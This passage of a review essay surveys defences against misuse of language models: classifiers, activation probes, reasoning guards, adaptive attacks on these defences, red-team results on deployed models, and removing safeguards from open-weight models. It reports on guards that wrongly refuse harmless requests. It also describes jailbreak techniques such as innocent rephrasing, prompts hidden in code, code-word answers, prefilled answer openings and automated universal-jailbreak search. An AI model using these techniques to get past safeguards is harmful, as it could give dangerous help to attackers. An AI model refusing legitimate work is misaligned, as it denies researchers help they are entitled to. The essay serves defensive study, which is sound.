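The best human attacks on the prototype mostly rephrased a harmful question as an innocent one or drew out very long answers that happened to match the grader's checklist. Rephrasing had also worked for OpenAI's adaptive attacker against reasoning models.

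Size helps classifiers too. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones caught more attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate. More training data and more kinds of text transformation generally helped as well.

### Making the classifiers cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through long, harmless computer code and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients, which looked innocent to a classifier that checked only the answer. These tricks made the model less capable, lowering Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another.

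The team's remedy was an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute than the older pair, so the team then added a smaller classifier to screen everything and pass on only the suspicious conversations, about 10% of traffic. The final version replaces that first screen with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already computed:

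$$p_t=\sigma\big(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\big).$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the model's internal activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability of harm. The team estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 FLOP per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

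Training a probe is hard because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to score every token, and a harmful conversation can begin with harmless text. The team averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest, so that training would not penalise the probe for rating a harmless opening as harmless.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier make fairly different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone. The proof that fast filters can't protect every model doesn't rule out such a probe, because the filter in that proof has no access to the model's internals.

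| System | Compute, relative to the older classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. After about 1,736 hours of attempts on the final system, nobody had found an attack that got it to answer all eight.

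The new system uses 3.5% as much compute as the older pair of classifiers. If the older pair added about 23.7% to the guarded model's compute, as Sharma and colleagues reported, the new system adds less than 1%. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with 15 million queries a day would refuse 7,500 of them, including some that it should refuse.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 measured for the older pair. The systems also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between rounds. The new system seems to use far less compute with no obvious loss of robustness.

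### Guards that reason internally or allocate compute by risk

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they decide whether a prompt is safe, which makes them slow. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-GUARD, a guard trained to do similar work without writing the text. Its teacher, another guard model, writes the most plausible innocent reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, then a comparison. LR-GUARD adds 32 special tokens to the prompt (eight for each reading and 16 for the comparison) and processes them all in one pass. Training pushes its internal activations at those tokens towards the teacher's activations for the matching text.

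LR-GUARD ran 19.4 times faster than its teacher on single prompts and was about as accurate, as measured by F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed harm and false alarms. Compared with an earlier guard that doesn't reason, built by two of LR-GUARD's authors, it scored 2.2 points higher on average on data like its training data and 3.4 points higher on other data. This is a modest sign that internal reasoning helps with unfamiliar prompts, though the two guards may differ in other ways. LR-GUARD can also write an explanation on request, but only after it has decided, so the explanation isn't a record of how it reached the decision.

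Other systems adjust how much compute they use for each prompt. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small classifier to the model's last layer and refuses prompts that the classifier rates as clearly harmful. It sends prompts that appear safe to a "twin", a copy of the model trained to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. For uncertain prompts, it runs both models at every token. If their predictions differ sharply, the twin chooses the next token. Otherwise, the system blends the two predictions.

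On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut PAIR's success rate from 70% to zero and that of a collection of older jailbreaks from 43.2% to 9.4%. But the full system did worse than the twin alone when the attacker wrote the first ten tokens of Llama-3-8B's answer, failing 3.3% of the time compared with 0.6%.

*Capability-Routed Guard* gives uncertain prompts less compute. A second model identifies what the user is asking for, removes suspicious framing and rates the risk. The guard blocks high-risk prompts and lets low-risk ones through with normal reasoning. For those in between, it caps the target model's reasoning (at 1,024 tokens for Gemini), because some jailbreaks need long reasoning to work. The guard reduced the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 12% for CoT-Hijacking and from 100% to 4% for SEAL. Wrongful refusals on XSTest rose from 11.4% to 12.0% for Gemini and from 4.8% to 8.8% for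 OpenAI's o4-mini. Because the guard also rewrites prompts and checks answers, these results don't show that shorter reasoning caused the improvement.

Xu and colleagues tested five defences against 13 attacks on two open models. The most effective defence was a guard that inspects the hidden state, the model's internal activations for the prompt. It stopped at least 96% of otherwise successful attempts for 11 of the attacks, using about 300 extra tokens and three extra seconds. It did much worse against an attack spread over several messages (stopping 32% and 46% of attempts on the two models) and against translated requests (20% and 49%). Llama Guard, a widely used separate classifier, stopped none of the successful PAIR attempts on the Llama model. A defence that rewrites the model's answers used the most extra compute, about 2,300 tokens and 30 seconds, and protected less reliably.

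### Results against adaptive attacks

Most of the attacks in those comparisons predate the defences. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Four were filters, which the team tested on prompt injection. Attacks got past three, including Google's commercial Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

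Running the model more than once didn't prevent this either. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the material it was reading. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without using knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

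SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and the Constitutional Classifiers weren't among the 12, so these results don't directly apply to them. The automated attacks on the four filters also used each filter's confidence score to improve step by step, an advantage Anthropic's red-teamers lacked. A prompt injection has to work only once, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers needed a single method that drew out detailed answers to a whole set of questions.

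However, Cunningham and colleagues report that stronger attackers, experts outside the reward programme, found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage classifier system using automated tools and substantial effort. Programme participants had found none in 569,000 queries to that system, so finding none in 198,000 queries to the newest version is limited reassurance.

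## What do these findings mean for safeguards against misuse?

Developers can make misuse take more time and effort, but no combination of model size, adversarial training and reasoning compute has yet reliably stopped skilled, persistent attackers. Companies therefore also protect their strongest models with classifiers, account bans and vetted access. Anyone running a model with public weights can remove most of these protections.

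### What a safeguard has to withstand

A misuse safeguard has to stop people from getting serious help with projects such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a single harmful answer rarely gives them that much help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's abilities and safety tests, explains that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. That person would want a universal jailbreak, which would keep working at every step.

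Language models can substantially help non-experts plan laboratory work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used leading models to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet.

The safeguard also has to let biologists and security researchers do their jobs, although they ask many of the same questions as attackers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than it would like. When the model was released in June 2026, most requests about biology and chemistry went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

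A low average success rate may not be enough against a patient attacker. If each attempt independently works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. OpenAI found that the success rate per attempt roughly halved when human attackers faced o1-preview at its highest reasoning level instead of its lowest. Halving the 1% rate would lower the chance of a success in 100 attempts only to 39%. To keep that chance at 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01%.

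This calculation also ignores what attackers learn from each refusal.

Account bans help a great deal if the attacker needs a fresh stroke of luck for every answer. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p=1\%$, and each failure leads to a ban with probability $q=5\%$. The chance of a success before the ban is then

$$\frac{p}{p+q-pq}\approx 17\%.$$

The chance of getting ten separate answers from one account is less than one in 50 million. But an attacker with a universal jailbreak succeeds almost every time. Attackers can also open new accounts, so how well a ban works depends on how well the company recognises returning users.

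### How deployed systems have held up

By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

But the attacks had become harder to find. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got one model to help with biological misuse. Doing the same with another leading model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

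That fortyfold increase comes from a single pair of models, and progress elsewhere was much slower. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies, who leads the Institute team that carries out these attacks, calls time a "pretty rough metric" because it depends on the team's skill and prior knowledge.

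Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and robustness training, not to smarter models. In the public attack competition mentioned earlier, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

Attackers also improved in 2026. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how Davies's team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a leading model. The model first refused, then gave a recipe for making a lethal mixture at home. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

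Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a more systematic test, in which the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak made the model produce forbidden content in response to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent.

Fable 5 held up better in its first tests. An external bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults, produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cyber safeguards in over 1,000 hours. Outside companies also failed to find one for long tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. SC Media reports a narrower success against the same safeguards on Opus 4.8, where Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser after five days of work with custom software.

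A thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak is encouraging, but the Institute made progress in a short test, which suggests that who is attacking matters more than how many hours they spend.

### What the companies rely on

OpenAI now combines several safeguards. It trains its models to reason about safety rules and to resist jailbreaks. Fast classifiers, some of which use the model's internal activations, flag conversations about dangerous subjects, and a second model then reasons about whether to block the answer. OpenAI therefore uses part of its inference compute for a separate checker rather than for longer reasoning by the model that answers. It also restricts or bans suspicious accounts and gives vetted researchers wider access.

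The training caused a large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the GPT-6 family, which was released in September 2026. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that each model refused without help from the classifiers. GPT-6 Sol and Luna cost less than Astra.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
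| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on all of OpenAI's main tests of biological and chemical ability, yet it refused far more of these jailbreaks. OpenAI credits its robustness training. Capability can't explain the difference, and neither can the mere presence of reasoning, because both are reasoning models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that hadn't supplied any of the training data, so the models had learned more than a fixed list of attacks.

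However, the comparison exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's attacker models wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, and a fixed set of prompts can't adapt to the new models. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too much.

Astra also did better against adaptive attackers who hold long conversations. When an attacker gets $n$ attempts, OpenAI counts the defense as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a much better measure for misuse than an average over single attempts, because a persistent attacker can keep trying.

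Some of the extra safety came with more refusals of legitimate requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Before the release, OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single GPU, for one part of its automated search for jailbreaks. This estimate counts only the compute used by the model under attack. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI still thinks any deep learning model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and difficult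 to find.

Anthropic has a similar aim but puts more emphasis on separate classifiers. It thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and wants the remaining ones to be slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, which should help it find attacks spread over many requests.

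After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that its classifiers are separate from the model, so they keep running even if someone gets past the model's refusals, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic also said that the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general, already public information. This is a reasonable defence of a layered system, though Anthropic was defending its own product.

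Safeguards matter more as models improve. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, according to the model's September 2026 system card. The public version, Fable 5.1, has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

Google DeepMind also uses adversarial training, as described earlier for Gemini 2.5. Its results concern prompt injection, though, so they provide little evidence of how well Gemini resists requests for dangerous information.

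### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer can choose how to train it but can't control how other people run it.

When people can download a model, safeguards that use inference compute are the easiest to remove. Someone running the model can cut its reasoning short, write the beginning of its answer, or read forbidden material in its reasoning. They can also leave out any classifier that the developer recommends. The developer has no account to ban and can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

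The effects of adversarial training stay in a model's weights, but further training can undo them. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals from 22 open models to use them as attackers. Further training doesn't shrink a model, but size mainly makes the model more expensive to run, and an attacker who has trained away its refusals no longer needs a jailbreak.

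According to a summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The difference is probably larger for a determined user, because a jailbreak has to work on every new request, while retraining an open-weight model removes its refusals permanently.

Developers could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing harmful material from its training data. The Institute cites early evidence that this can prevent some harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but it isn't clear how precise or effective the method is in practice. If it works, the model has less to reveal, no matter how its owner runs it. The method would be harder to apply to cyberattacks, because finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

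Open models also limit what safeguards on closed ones can achieve. The Institute cites estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If dangerous abilities reach open models with the same lag, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would delay misuse by less than a year. The Institute calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare other defences. The delay could be longer for biology if developers of open models leave the relevant knowledge out of them.

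### Can defenders gain the upper hand?

Researchers disagree about where lasting protection will come from, partly because they draw on different experiments.

Zaremba and colleagues suggest that inference compute may finally allow robustness to benefit from scale. They contrast this hope with earlier research, quoting Nicholas Carlini's remark in a talk that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear rules.

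The results for reasoning compute were weakest on misuse, where the rules are often ambiguous. A model also can't determine by reasoning longer whether someone asking a biology question works for a hospital or a terrorist group. Vetting users addresses that problem more directly.

Howe and colleagues think that adversarial training of larger models could give defenders an advantage in the long run, but they are extrapolating from small classifiers and mainly from one method of attack.

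Companies have since scaled up adversarial training far beyond those experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained with as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red trained against a range of defending models and specializes mainly in prompt injection. In one test against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against that model.

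That result is impressive, but it measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training data. Even at a 0.05% success rate, a thousand independent attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success. The protection also seems not to have carried over to jailbreaks about biology. In OpenAI's later test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the severe ones, compared with 12.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had to train against jailbreaks as well. So far, the evidence supports the idea that more adversarial training works, but not that developers can stop thinking about which attacks to include.

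Tseng and colleagues are more pessimistic. They conclude from their work on Go that developers can't rely on superhuman ability and simple defences for robustness, and that a robust Go program will probably need significant design changes. Their evidence is strong because retrained attackers beat every defence in the study.

But nobody was trying to catch those attackers. A company can watch for attacks and change its defences while one is under way, so a safeguard against misuse might work well enough even if the model isn't robust in Tseng and colleagues' sense.

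OpenAI and Anthropic both accept the case for layering safeguards. It rests on the UK AI Security Institute's finding that experts took longer to find jailbreaks, and on the companies' own bug bounties. Arithmetic also favors layers if their mistakes are independent. If a model and a classifier each miss one attack in 100, only one in 10,000 gets past both, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63% to 1%.

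The model and the classifier are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes, since an innocent-sounding rewording could easily fool both. If one attack in 100 fools the model and half of those also fool the classifier, one in 200 gets through, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is back up to 39%. OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to reduce shared failures, but it can only learn how well this works by attacking the whole system.

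It is also hard to say how much effort a jailbreak should require for safeguards to be adequate. If finding one takes an expert seven hours, that would probably stop a lone novice, at least until somebody publishes a jailbreak or automates the search, but it wouldn't deter a state weapons programme. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who can best afford to pay for that expert work.
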